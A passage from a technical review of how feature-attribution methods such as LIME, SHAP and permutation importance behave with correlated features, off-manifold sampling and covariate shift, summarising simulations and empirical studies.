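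In all of these simulations, the experimenter knows the rule behind the data, but a trained model may have learned a different one. Suppose one sensor records the outdoor temperature plus the heat of its own electronics, and a second records only that heat. Ice-cream sales depend on the outdoor temperature alone. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first, so it relies on a sensor that has no relation to sales by itself. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that LIME can give suppressors non-zero importance. Doing so is an error if the explanation should describe what drives sales, but correct if it should describe the model.

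### An outlier detector

Frye and colleagues built a test for Shapley values in which outliers are unusual only in their combination of feature values. Each point has 20 features, all noisy readings of a hidden variable that is either 0 or 1. In 99 per cent of the 10,000 points, every feature reflects the same hidden value. The outliers are the other 1 per cent, in which the first five features reflect the opposite value. An outlier might have values near 1 for its first five features and near 0 for the other fifteen.

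Frye and colleagues made eight such datasets, with noise whose standard deviation ranged from 0.01 to 0.15. They trained an isolation forest on each, which detects outliers by how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest. Each forest classified its dataset with 100 per cent accuracy. The right explanation of an outlier is that its first five features are inconsistent with the others, so they counted an explanation as right only if those five had the five largest attributions.

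With marginal sampling, about a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. With conditional sampling, far fewer were wrong at every noise level. Both methods sampled from the known distributions, which gave conditional sampling an advantage it lacks on real data.

The errors under marginal sampling arise because splicing makes ordinary cases look like outliers. One outlier has ones in its first five features and zeros in the other fifteen. If the explainer keeps the zeros and fills the first five features from a random record, half of the copies reproduce the outlier exactly, because half of all records consist entirely of ones. This happens even though the explainer has withheld the features that make the outlier unusual. An ordinary feature can also create an anomaly. If the explainer keeps only the zero in feature 7 and takes the rest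 from a record of ones, feature 7 differs from the other nineteen, and the explainer may attribute the anomaly to it. Conditional sampling fills the other features with zeros, so the copy looks normal.

The detector's outputs fit this account. When the explainer withheld the first five features, conditional sampling produced scores like those of ordinary data, while marginal sampling produced many scores in the outlier range.

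The criterion is strict. One misplaced feature makes an explanation wrong, and a random ranking has a 1 in 15,504 chance of passing. In an example with a noise level of 0.05, feature 7 ranked above three of the five correct features but below the other two. An error rate of two thirds can therefore include explanations that are partly correct.

A smaller simulation by Frye and colleagues shows a similar failure in averages over a whole dataset. They compare its two binary features to disease severity and treatment intensity, and its outcome to death. Sicker patients get more treatment and die more often, but at a given severity treatment slightly lowers mortality. The researchers averaged the Shapley values for the true outcome over all patients, which should divide the model's accuracy between the features. Marginal sampling gave treatment a negative share, as if the model would predict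 better without it. This happened because marginal sampling put too much weight on rare combinations, such as mild cases with intensive treatment. Conditional sampling gave both features positive shares.

### Permutation importance with correlated features

Frye and colleagues knew that their detector was accurate on the data, but not what it had learned elsewhere. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019), whose journal version is *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021), examined how different kinds of model behave away from the data. It studied permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much the model's error rises. Like marginal sampling, shuffling gives records values from other records. Unlike LIME, permutation importance produces one score per feature for the whole model.

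Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The first five features have a weight of 1, and the others have weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. All the features are independent except the first two, whose correlation parameter is either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network on 2,000 records and repeated the simulation 50 times.

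All three models gave the right ranking when the features were independent, but at a correlation of 0.9 only the linear model did. The forest and the neural network ranked the first two features above the three other features with the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. In a second experiment, the researchers reduced the first two weights to 0.8 and varied the correlation in seven steps from 0 to 0.9 and the number of records from 100 to 5,000. More data removed the bias when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

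In a simpler simulation, the outcome equals the first feature plus noise, and the second feature is irrelevant but correlated with the first at 0.9. For the input (0.9, 0.1), the right output is 0.9, but records with such values are very rare. In a random forest trained on this data, a tree that reaches this region through splits on the first feature predicts something near 0.9, while a tree that reaches it through splits on the second predicts something near 0.1. The forest averages its trees, so its output falls in between and depends on the irrelevant second feature. This bias appears consistently when the forest is retrained on new data.

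Neural networks failed differently from forests. Across 100 networks, predictions varied much more away from the data than near it, so a single network's predictions may fluctuate in the corners without data, and shuffling counts these fluctuations as importance. Retraining a neural network may therefore change its explanation, while an explanation of a forest is likely to share credit among correlated features in a predictable way.

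In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature simulation and tried to keep the shuffled records realistic. Their main method transforms each feature to follow a bell curve and predicts it from the others. It then shuffles only the prediction errors, adds them back to the predictions and returns the result to the original scale. If two features are closely related, the errors are small, so the new value of one stays close to the value predicted from the other.

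They also calculated the correct importance under such restricted shuffling. With independent features, it is 0.167 for each feature with a weight of 1. When the first two features have a correlation of 0.9, it falls to 0.033 for both, because neither can vary much once the other is known, and hardly changes for the rest. The first feature should therefore tie with the third if the user wants to know the weights, and rank far below it if the user wants to know what each feature adds to the others. The forest in Hooker and Mentch's simulation ranked the first feature above the third, which is wrong for both purposes.

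Ordinary shuffling again inflated the importance of the first two features for the random forest. For the neural network, unlike in Hooker and Mentch's experiment, their importance stayed close to what it was when the features were independent. The new network explained about 99 per cent of the variation in fresh data, so it had probably learned a nearly linear function that it also followed in the empty corners. The risk therefore depends on how a particular network was trained. With restricted shuffling, the scores for the linear model and the network were close to the correct values, while the forest's scores varied more. The simulation suits restricted shuffling unusually well, because the method's guarantee requires a Gaussian copula, the type of dependence the experimenters used to generate the correlation.

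Borgonovo and colleagues found much larger distortions when they fitted a regression that includes products of pairs of features to 506 records of real Boston house prices, which averaged 22.5. The right attributions are unknown, but some of the results are plainly absurd. Shuffling the column ZN, which describes residential zoning, gave it an importance of about 220, compared with 0.72 under the restricted method and 54 under an alternative restriction. SHAP gave the property-tax rate an attribution of 448 for a house priced at 8.8, for which the model predicted 6.0. Since Shapley values add up to the difference between the prediction and the average, the other features must have received a total of about −465. The model predicted a price of −1,000 for one of the spliced inputs behind these figures.

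No type of model is safe or unsafe in general. The random forest was the most affected model in the simulation but the least affected on the Boston data. A forest can only average outcomes from its training data, so it cannot predict a price of −1,000. A regression with products of features can, because multiplying two unusual values can give an extreme result. In the simulation, the linear model had no products and matched the true rule, so it extrapolated correctly.

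### Credit for a feature that the model ignores

Sampling on the manifold can produce errors too. Taufiq and colleagues used two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.85 and a function that returns the first feature. They explained this function directly, without training a model, so the correct attribution for the second feature is zero if the explanation should describe the function.

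With conditional sampling, the second feature nevertheless got the larger attribution for more than 30 per cent of 500 points. The conditional formula from the linear example of Heskes and colleagues gives almost the same figure. With the numbers of this test, the two Shapley values are

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12 \cdot 0.85\,x_2, \qquad \phi_1 = x_1 - \tfrac12 \cdot 0.85\,x_2 .$$

When a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the two features have correlation $\rho = 0.85$, the conditional Shapley values at the point (0.5, 1) are 0.425 for $x_2$ and 0.075 for $x_1$. The ignored feature gets the larger value, in absolute terms, whenever $x_1$ lies between 0 and $\rho x_2$. For normally distributed features, the probability of this is $\tfrac12 - \arccos(\rho)/\pi$, which is 32 per cent at a correlation of 0.85 and approaches 50 per cent as the correlation approaches 1. Marginal sampling never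 ranked the ignored feature first, and ManifoldShap, which restricts interventions to the manifold, did so for 4 per cent of the points.

Taufiq and colleagues then added five times the second feature to the function outside a region that holds 99.9 per cent of the data. The test error was still zero, but with marginal sampling the second feature now ranked first for more than half of the points, compared with about 10 per cent with ManifoldShap. A function's behaviour on a tiny fraction of the data can therefore dominate marginal attributions, although the researchers designed this function to produce that effect. Hooker and Mentch's forests are better evidence of what happens without such a design, because the forests' errors came from ordinary training.

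The same researchers also tested a deliberately biased classifier on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida. The classifier used only race for realistic records and two invented columns, both correlated with race, for unrealistic ones. Marginal and conditional sampling both ranked an invented column first more often than race. Marginal sampling did so because it queried the classifier on unrealistic records, and conditional sampling did so because it gave the invented columns credit for their correlation with race. ManifoldShap never ranked an invented column first, but it used the classifier's own boundary between realistic and unrealistic records, which an auditor would have to guess.

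### What carries over to LIME

These experiments tested Shapley values or permutation importance, not LIME. Their results apply most directly to LIME where they concern the independent replacement of features, which LIME takes further than either method. In the outlier test, tabular LIME would draw all 20 features separately, about half of them near 0 and half near 1. All 20 would be near the same value in only one perturbation out of 524,288, so a typical run of 5,000 would contain no ordinary points.

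LIME would probably fail this test completely at its default settings. There is no reason for the detector to treat a pattern of zeros and ones differently from the same pattern with the zeros and ones swapped. If it treats them alike, its average output over LIME's perturbations is about the same whether a feature is near 0 or near 1, and the default kernel is too wide to change this much. All 20 coefficients would then be close to zero, including those of the first five features. The linear surrogate is also partly responsible, because a weighted sum of features cannot represent that some of them differ from the rest.

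The bias that Hooker and Mentch found in random forests would also affect LIME's coefficients. In their simpler problem, suppose the forest returns the value of the first feature when the two features fall in the same or neighbouring quarters of their range, and the average of the two otherwise. Pairs in more distant quarters are rare in the data but make up six of the sixteen combinations that LIME draws equally often. For an input in the top quarter on both features, the limit formula for LIME's coefficients gives 0.29 for the first feature and 0.21 for the second. The coefficients would be 0.5 and 0 for a model that had learned the true rule everywhere. LIME would describe the forest correctly, but a user could easily conclude that the second feature affects the outcome.

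LIME's weighting towards nearby points may limit the harm from off-manifold sampling. Hooker and Mentch themselves write that methods such as LIME "do not suffer from extrapolation", because they examine the model close to real data. In the outlier test, a narrow kernel could even give the right answer. A copy of the outlier with one of its first five features changed has only four that disagree with the rest, so it should look less anomalous, while a copy with one of the other fifteen changed has six and should look more anomalous. The coefficients would then single out the first five features, although none of these copies occurs in the data.

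LIME's default kernel is too wide for it to match a model closely. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) found that on a 13-column wine dataset, LIME's average error in matching a random forest rose from 0.04 at a kernel width of 0.1 to 0.38 at the default of 2.7. Part of this increase is expected because they measured the error over a larger region when the kernel was wider.

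Narrowing the kernel can make LIME's explanations unstable. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which this happened at small widths, such as 0.25. At that width, a perturbation at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of 0.018, and one at a distance of 1 has practically none, so a handful of random samples determines the result. The problem would be extreme in the outlier test, where about one perturbation in 50,000 moves no more than one of the 20 features to the opposite value. A narrow kernel would give almost all the samples negligible weight unless LIME also drew them closer to the explained point.

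### Simulations with LIME itself

The most informative simulation of LIME with correlated features is in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence* (Conti, Daka and colleagues, 2026). It separates what determines the outcome in the data from what the model uses. The data have three informative features, which determine the class, and seven redundant ones. Each redundant feature mixes the informative features with random noise, in proportions set by $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the redundant features follow exactly from the informative ones, and at $\lambda = 1$ they are pure noise.

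Conti and colleagues trained a random forest, ran LIME 50 times on each of 50 points and recorded the three features with the largest attributions in every run. They then compared these with the three informative features and with the forest's own top three. If a fraction $p$ of the runs return exactly the reference set, the score is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} + \log 7 .$$

The second term comes from a prior probability of one in eight, since each of the three features could be relevant or not. The score is 0 if one run in eight agrees and about 1.95 if half do.

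When the redundant features contained little noise, LIME's attributions matched the forest much better than they matched the true rule. The forest relied heavily on these features, which carried nearly the same information as the three informative ones, and LIME's attributions reflected this. Scoring LIME against only the informative features would have counted the forest's reliance on redundant features as LIME's error. The features also depend on each other most at low noise, which makes LIME's perturbations least realistic there, but LIME still matched the forest better than the rule.

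From $\lambda = 0.7$ upwards, the redundant features were too noisy to be useful, so the forest had to rely on the informative ones, and the two scores converged. Between 0.5 and 0.7, LIME agreed more with the true rule than with the forest it was supposed to explain. When Conti and colleagues narrowed the kernel at $\lambda = 0.65$, the score for agreement with the forest moved towards the score for agreement with the true rule. They suggest that a wide kernel misses sharp curves in the forest's output near the explained points. Off-manifold samples could also explain the change, because a narrower kernel gives less weight to copies that change many features at once. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Its averages also exclude points where all or none of the 50 runs agreed with the reference set, because the score there is infinite.

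LIME's rankings can be unreliable even when features are independent. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) describes a simulation with ten independent features whose true weights are evenly spaced between 0.4 and 1, 0.6 and 1, or 0.8 and 1. LIME explained 50 random forest predictions 50 times each. Its rankings changed more from run to run when the weights were closer together, and more with ten features than with five. A simulation that counts wrong rankings therefore needs a version with independent features for comparison. Otherwise, researchers may attribute errors caused by ordinary sampling noise to unrealistic inputs.

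Two other simulations compare LIME with SHAP as correlation increases, and their results differ. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) reports that the two methods stay closely aligned on data with blocks of correlated features. This agreement supports applying results about Shapley values to LIME, although two methods that sample in similar ways can make the same errors.

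*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025) reports that correlation between features affected SHAP and LIME differently in decision trees trained on logical rules. These rules included XOR, where the outcome is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1, and NOT, where the outcome reverses the first feature and the second is irrelevant. Under XOR, correlation raised the importance that SHAP gave to the second feature and made it less stable, while LIME's attributions were among the least affected. This is mathematically expected for LIME, because its default sampling ignores correlation, so correlation can change its coefficients only by changing the tree. LIME was still inaccurate under NOT, where it overrated the irrelevant feature. A feature that the tree ignores gets a coefficient of zero apart from random error, so either the trees had learned to use the irrelevant feature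 or the sampling noise was large.

Selbæk and Hammer's simulations include LIME with binning switched off and use eight features with correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85. They add up the effects that an explanation assigns to the features and test how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new data, rather than comparing rankings. They prove that partial dependence plots, which show the average prediction as one feature varies, give the best possible additive summary when features are independent but may not when features are dependent. Across their simulated and real datasets, the best method depended on how strongly the features were related. SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence plots with independent features but did best on real data with dependent ones, even though the version they used fills in missing features by marginal sampling.

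## Tests in which the data change between training and use

In the experiments so far, researchers compared samplers and models on fixed data, but in practice data change. If the user gives LIME new reference data after a covariate shift, its explanation can change even though the model hasn't. If the user keeps an old explanation, it may describe the model badly on the new inputs. But a shift can also make LIME's unusual perturbations more useful, because some of them start to occur in real data.

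### New reference data for an unchanged model

Suppose that the bank's credit score is income in thousands, so the model is $f(x) = x$ and a customer who earns 3,200 scores 3.2. LIME explains this customer's score twice. The first time, the incomes in the reference data are spread evenly between 0 and 4. Then the bank opens a branch in a richer district, and the incomes in the new reference data are spread evenly between 2 and 6. By the formula for additive models, the coefficient for income is the model's average in the customer's bin minus its average over the other three bins.

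| Reference data | Averages of the four bins | Customer's bin | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 | Fourth | 3.5 − 1.5 = +2.0 |
| 2 to 6 | 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | Second | 3.5 − 4.17 = −0.67 |

The model, customer and score are the same in both rows, but the customer's income counts in their favor in one row and against them in the other. Every value LIME draws is an ordinary income, so off-manifold sampling does not cause this reversal.

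This reversal is defensible because an attribution compares a person with a population, but only if the user wants that comparison and knows which population LIME used. An income of 3,200 is high among the old customers and low among the new ones, so someone who asks why their score differs from other people's should get a different answer in each case. Shapley values also change sign here. For a linear model with independent features, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the value of the first feature as $a(x_1 - \mu_1)$, where $a$ is the feature's weight in the model and $\mu_1$ is its mean. This is $3.2 - 2 = 1.2$ with the old customers and $3.2 - 4 = -0.8$ with the new ones. A customer who took the negative coefficient as advice to earn less would be mistaken, because an extra 1,000 adds one point to the score in both cases.

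The defence is also weaker for LIME than for Shapley values, because LIME compares whole bins. If the reference data shift slightly, from between 0 and 4 to between 0.3 and 4.3, the customer falls into the third bin instead of the fourth. LIME's coefficient then drops from 2.0 to 0.67, while the Shapley value drops only from 1.2 to 0.9. If the bank refreshed its reference data every month, some customers' explanations could change abruptly after a small drift in incomes.

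Turning off LIME's binning removes the reversal. Patel (2026) points out in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* that LIME's coefficient is then a slope per standard deviation of the training data. The standard deviation is 1.15 for both populations, so both coefficients are 1.15. If the training incomes were instead spread evenly between 0 and 8, the coefficient would double, even though the model would still add one point per 1,000 of income.

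Tabular LIME ignores correlations in the reference data, so it does not respond when the relations between features change but each feature's distribution stays the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* describes this kind of shift as challenging to detect. Its example uses conditional Shapley values, which do respond to it.

### An explanation that fits only the old data

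An explanation can match a model's predictions on every input in a dataset and still name the wrong feature. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives an example with two perfectly correlated features. The model predicts 1 whenever $x_2$ is at least zero, but the explanation uses $x_1$ instead, with the same threshold. The two agree on every input in the original data, so the explanation has a fidelity of 100 per cent and those data cannot reveal the error. If the features later become independent, and each is positive half the time, agreement falls to 50 per cent.

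Lakkaraju and colleagues list LIME among the methods that are fragile because they fit the model on one distribution of inputs, but the example does not describe LIME well. LIME draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ separately, so it would attribute the output to $x_2$ alone, just as it attributed the pension-only model's output entirely to the pension in the two-feature table. The mistake is a risk for explainers that query the model only on realistic inputs.

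LIME's samples can therefore be a better guide than real data after a correlation breaks. In the earlier bank example, customers have either both a salary and a pension or neither. Here, the bank's model approves only people with both. The government then lets employees opt out of workplace pensions and other people join them, and all four combinations become equally common. The bank keeps its model. The table compares two surrogates fitted before the change. One uses LIME's sampling with equal weights, and the other uses only real customers and splits the credit equally between the two features.

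| Samples behind the surrogate | Mean squared error on old customers | Mean squared error on new customers |
|---|---|---|
| All four combinations, as in LIME | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Real customers only | 0 | 0.13 |

Realistic sampling describes the model better than LIME does before the change, but worse afterwards. Before the change, the bank had no customers with a salary but no pension, but LIME had already queried the model about such people. The surrogate based on real customers had no data on them, so it returns 0.5. LIME also does better on new customers for all four models in the earlier two-feature table.

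This advantage arises when a correlation weakens and the same model stays in use. If the customers simply became older, LIME's samples of young doctors would not help. Even a surrogate that correctly predicts the model's decisions may not predict who will repay, because such customers were absent from the model's training data and its decisions about them may be bad.

### Court, school and health records

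Lakkaraju and colleagues tested how well explanations match a model's predictions after a real change of population, using three datasets that each cover two places. The models predicted new crimes among 31,000 defendants released on bail in two US states, on-time graduation among 19,000 students from two school districts, and diabetes among 22,000 patients from two Californian counties. For each dataset, the researchers built the explanations on data from one place and measured fidelity in both, as the share of people for whom the explanation and the model gave the same prediction.

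They compared LIME and SHAP with MUSE, which describes a whole model by a set of if-then rules fitted to real records, and with their own method, ROPE (Robust Post hoc Explanations). ROPE looks for the explanation $E$ that still matches the black-box model $f$ after the worst small change to each record:

$$\hat{E} = \arg\min_{E}\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\bigl(E(x+\delta),\, f(x+\delta)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

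Here $\ell$ is the penalty for a mismatch, and $\Delta$ is the set of permitted changes, which limits both the total change and the change to any one feature. The original aim was to guard against shifts that move the whole population by the same $\delta$. The worst-case error under such shifts is hard to compute, so ROPE minimises an upper bound in which every record gets its own worst change. When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, changing $x_1$ alone reveals whether an explanation names $x_1$ although the model uses $x_2$. ROPE therefore deliberately queries the model at points that may lie off the manifold. For models with numerical outputs, ROPE guarantees that if the average worst-case error is at most $\epsilon$, then changing one feature within the limit moves the model's output and the explanation's output by amounts that differ by at most $2\epsilon$ on average.

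The table gives fidelity before and after the change of place when the black-box model was a five-layer neural network.

| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one set of rules | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several local sets of rules | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

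LIME lost 15 to 19 per cent of its fidelity, MUSE 21 to 23 per cent, and ROPE with several sets of rules 3 to 7 per cent. MUSE also lost the most on all three datasets when the researchers replaced the network with boosted trees, a random forest or a support vector machine. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that LIME and SHAP lost less fidelity than MUSE because they perturb their inputs, whereas MUSE relies entirely on the training data.

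That would support the idea that unrealistic samples help after a shift, but MUSE differs from LIME in too many other ways for the comparison to confirm it. Comparing MUSE with the single-set version of ROPE is more informative, since both describe the whole model with rules. On all three datasets, ROPE matched the model less well than MUSE before the shift and better after it, as in the pension example. This comparison is also imperfect, because ROPE also optimises for the worst case, which LIME does not.

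The researchers kept the surrogates LIME had fitted at a few representative records and applied the nearest one to each new defendant, rather than running LIME afresh. LIME's fall from 0.79 to 0.64 therefore measures how well old explanations apply to new people, who may be further from any of the representatives. A bank that runs LIME separately for every applicant would not face this problem in the same form.

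A further experiment gives some evidence against the idea that LIME's sampling protects it when correlations change. Lakkaraju and colleagues generated 5,000 artificial records with between two and ten features, trained a network on them, and then changed the correlations, the means or the variances. If independent sampling were a strong protection, LIME should have done especially well when the correlations changed. Instead, its loss of fidelity was nearly as large as MUSE's in that case, and it came closer to ROPE when the means or variances changed. The labels in this experiment were random, however, so the network had nothing real to learn, and its function may have been unusually irregular. (The researchers also report drawing one shared correlation from anywhere between −1 and 1, which is mathematically impossible for more than two features when the value is strongly negative.)

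They also tested how new reference data change the explanation of an unchanged model. They trained a logistic regression on bail data from one state, explained it using data from the other, and measured the distance between the explanation's coefficients and the true ones. The distance was 4.37 for LIME, 4.28 for SHAP and 2.69 for ROPE. This comparison favours ROPE, which in this test was also a logistic regression. LIME's coefficients are normally in units of probability and a logistic regression's are in log-odds, so the two could differ without any shift. The paper gives no distances for explanations built on the original data, so it does not show how much the shift contributed.

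### Differences between groups

A shift that affects only some people could make explanations less faithful for them than for others. Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation*, tested this only for LIME, with binning turned off and 1,000 perturbations per explanation. They simulated 20,000 people in two groups of about equal size, with a binary outcome that depended on two features. To create a covariate shift, they removed the members of one group who had low values of one feature from the training data, then tested on the full population. They measured the gap between the groups in how often LIME's surrogate agreed with the model.

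When the training data covered only 20 per cent of the affected group's range, the gap was 4.5 percentage points for a neural network with group membership as an input and 2.2 points for a logistic regression with the same input. Without that input, the gaps were 0.8 points for the network and 0.05 points for the regression. With full coverage, no gap exceeded 0.2 points. A different kind of shift had a much larger effect: the gap reached 27.6 points when the relation between the outcome and a feature differed strongly between the groups and the network did not have group membership as an input.

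The researchers then repeated the test on US census records, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than \$50,000. They removed men who worked long hours from the training data.

| Model | Gap with 20 per cent coverage | Gap with full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network with gender | 0.50 | 2.93 |
| Neural network without gender | 4.61 | 2.94 |
| Logistic regression with gender | 0.46 | 0.53 |
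| Logistic regression without gender | 2.14 | 0.41 |

In the real data, the shift widened the gap for models that did not use gender and narrowed it for those that did. In the simulation, however, the shift most harmed the models with group information, so the simulated result does not carry over directly to real data.

Mhasawade and colleagues suggest that a model trained on too little of a group's range generalises poorly to that group, which makes its explanations worse. Their design cannot separate this effect from a fault in LIME's sampling, because LIME took its reference data from the same narrowed training set as the model. Each narrowing therefore changed both the model's function and LIME's perturbations.

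### Distorted photographs and rounded ages

A photograph taken in fog or saved at low quality is a natural case of covariate shift, because its pixels change but its subject does not. In *Explainers in the Wild*, Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez (2021) compared explanations of the image classifier Inception V3's predictions for 70 photographs and distorted copies of each, covering 19 kinds of distortion at five strengths. They kept only pairs in which the classifier's two most likely classes stayed the same, which left between 58 and 199 of the 350 possible pairs for each kind of distortion, with fewer at the higher strengths. Even in these pairs, the explanations could differ drastically.

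Hepburn and Santos-Rodriguez attribute the disagreement between explanations to LIME's segmentation. LIME divides a picture into patches along its visible outlines, and noise or blur can move those outlines. The explanations of the original and altered pictures then refer to different patches, so they can disagree even if the classifier treats both pictures alike. This would happen even if every perturbed picture LIME generated looked natural. Image LIME needs no reference data, but its features depend on the picture much as tabular LIME's bins depend on the reference data.

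The researchers tried to make the explanations more stable by using a proximity kernel that measured how similar two pictures look to a person instead of counting blanked patches. The average distance between paired explanations fell from 1,181 to 739 with one measure of visual similarity and to 756 with another, but the standard deviations were almost as large as the averages. The distance is a sum of squared differences between coefficients, so it would also fall if the new kernels merely shrank all the coefficients, as a ridge penalty does when most samples get little weight.

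The study did not report how much LIME's explanations of the same picture varied from run to run. Patel measured this variation in a test on census records. Patel trained a random forest on exact ages, then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band before giving it to the model, as might happen if another department began to store ages in bands. The six versions of the test used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. For each version, Patel explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people, running LIME five times per person with LIME's own binning turned off, and compared the change in age's attribution with the change between two runs on the exact ages.

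Only two of the six versions changed LIME's attribution by more than it varied between ordinary runs. The sampling version of SHAP, which was more repeatable, showed a change beyond its own noise in all six. Without the control, a researcher could easily have reported LIME's random variation as an effect of the new data. The test provides little evidence about reference data, because LIME drew its perturbations from the exact ages throughout.

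The same problem led Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, to leave LIME out of their experiments on changing data. They argued that they would be unable to tell whether an explanation had changed because of the data or because of random sampling.

### People who used LIME to anticipate a shift

In the original LIME paper, explanations helped people predict how a classifier would perform on new data. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this with a classifier of newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. It was right for 94.0 per cent of the held-out posts but only 57.3 per cent of a new collection of web pages on the same subjects, because it relied on message headers and authors' names. They trained a second classifier after removing many of these words. It scored 88.6 per cent on the posts and 69.0 per cent on the web pages, so anyone choosing by accuracy on the posts would have picked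 the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

The participants were online workers with a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. They saw explanations of both classifiers for six posts, with up to six words in each explanation, and were asked which classifier would do better in the real world. Each explanation method was tested with 100 people, and with every method people usually chose the better classifier. LIME did somewhat better than a simple procedure that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. It worked best when an algorithm chose the six posts so that their explanations covered many different words.

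Other participants tried to improve the worse classifier by marking words that it should ignore. After each of three rounds, the researchers retrained it without those words. Its accuracy on the web pages rose, although the participants never saw those pages. The three rounds took participants just under 11 minutes per classifier. When the algorithm chose the posts, the rounds removed about 200 words.

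Off-manifold sampling may partly explain this success. In newsgroup posts, headers and names accompany the religious content. LIME deletes words at random, so many of its perturbations keep some of the content but lose the header, and a classifier that only counts words sees them as similar to web pages. A sampler restricted to realistic posts would have kept the header and content together, and LIME might then have divided the weight between them. This is a conjecture, because the experiment did not include such a sampler. The simpler deletion procedure also creates unnatural texts, and it worked nearly as well.

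Ribeiro and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they added ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10 per cent of one class and 20 per cent of the other, but in the test data it was equally common in both. They trained pairs of random forests whose validation accuracies were nearly equal but whose test accuracies differed by at least five percentage points. A simulated user, who distrusted predictions that relied on the artificial words, chose the better forest most reliably with LIME's explanations. The relation between the words and the outcome changes in this test, so it is not strictly a covariate shift. The same may be true of the newsgroup experiment, since an author's name can indicate the subject of a post but not of a web page.

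The best-known experiment in "Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used a deliberately bad classifier for wolves and huskies. It was trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood on snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, and 3 did after also seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the same photographs a second time without explanations, so part of the change may come from having longer to think.

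In all these experiments, people succeeded because they could see that a header or a patch of snow had nothing to do with the question. LIME showed them what the model relied on, but they had to know for themselves what would change. A bank clerk who sees that a model relies on "years at current address" may not know whether that will still be a useful guide next year.

### Faults in the explanation and faults in the model

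When a model makes more mistakes on new data, its explanations may look worse even if they describe it correctly. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) measured the model's accuracy separately from the explanation's fidelity to the model, using California house prices. Eshbaugh trained a neural network on the middle 80 per cent of homes by local income, fitted one linear surrogate to it, and tested both on the homes in the lowest- and highest-income areas. Unlike LIME's local surrogates, this one describes the whole model.

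| Homes | Fidelity to the network (R²) | Network's prediction error | Surrogate's prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80 per cent | about 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lowest-income 10 per cent | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Highest-income 10 per cent | about 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

At the high end, the network's predictions became much worse, but the surrogate followed the network as closely as before. At the low end, the network was almost as accurate as in the middle, but the surrogate no longer matched it. Neither kind of failure is therefore a reliable sign of the other. (R² also falls when the network's outputs vary less, which may explain part of the drop at the low end.)

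Zafar and colleagues studied a naturally occurring shift by training models on a US survey of household spending from 2017 to 2019 and testing them on the 2020 survey, after the pandemic had changed how people spent. A random forest's chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one fell slightly, from 85.9 to 84.5 per cent. The five most important features stayed in the same order according to TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for tree-based models that gives the same result every time.

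In another test, Zafar and colleagues added noise to age and race in criminal-justice records. The model's false positive rate in the protected group rose from 38 to 70 per cent, yet TreeSHAP's explanations stayed largely the same. They call this a blind spot, which is a fair warning to anyone who uses stable explanations as evidence that a model still works. But it is not a fault in the explanations as such, because the model had not changed and a stable description of it may well have been correct. The test also goes beyond covariate shift, because adding noise to a person's recorded age while keeping the outcome fixed changes the relation between the two.

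An experiment on card fraud at first appears to show that explanations become less faithful under covariate shift. Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, trained an isolation forest on the earliest 60 per cent of about 590,000 transactions and applied it to four later periods. The distributions of more than half of the 376 features had changed, but two tests detected no change in the relation between the features and fraud. Ozechi explained the forest with ExIFFI, which calculates feature importance from the forest's splits and so needs no perturbations. To measure fidelity, Ozechi replaced a transaction's five most important features with typical values from the training period and recorded how much the forest's score changed. The change in score was 9.1 per cent smaller in the last of the four later periods than in the first.

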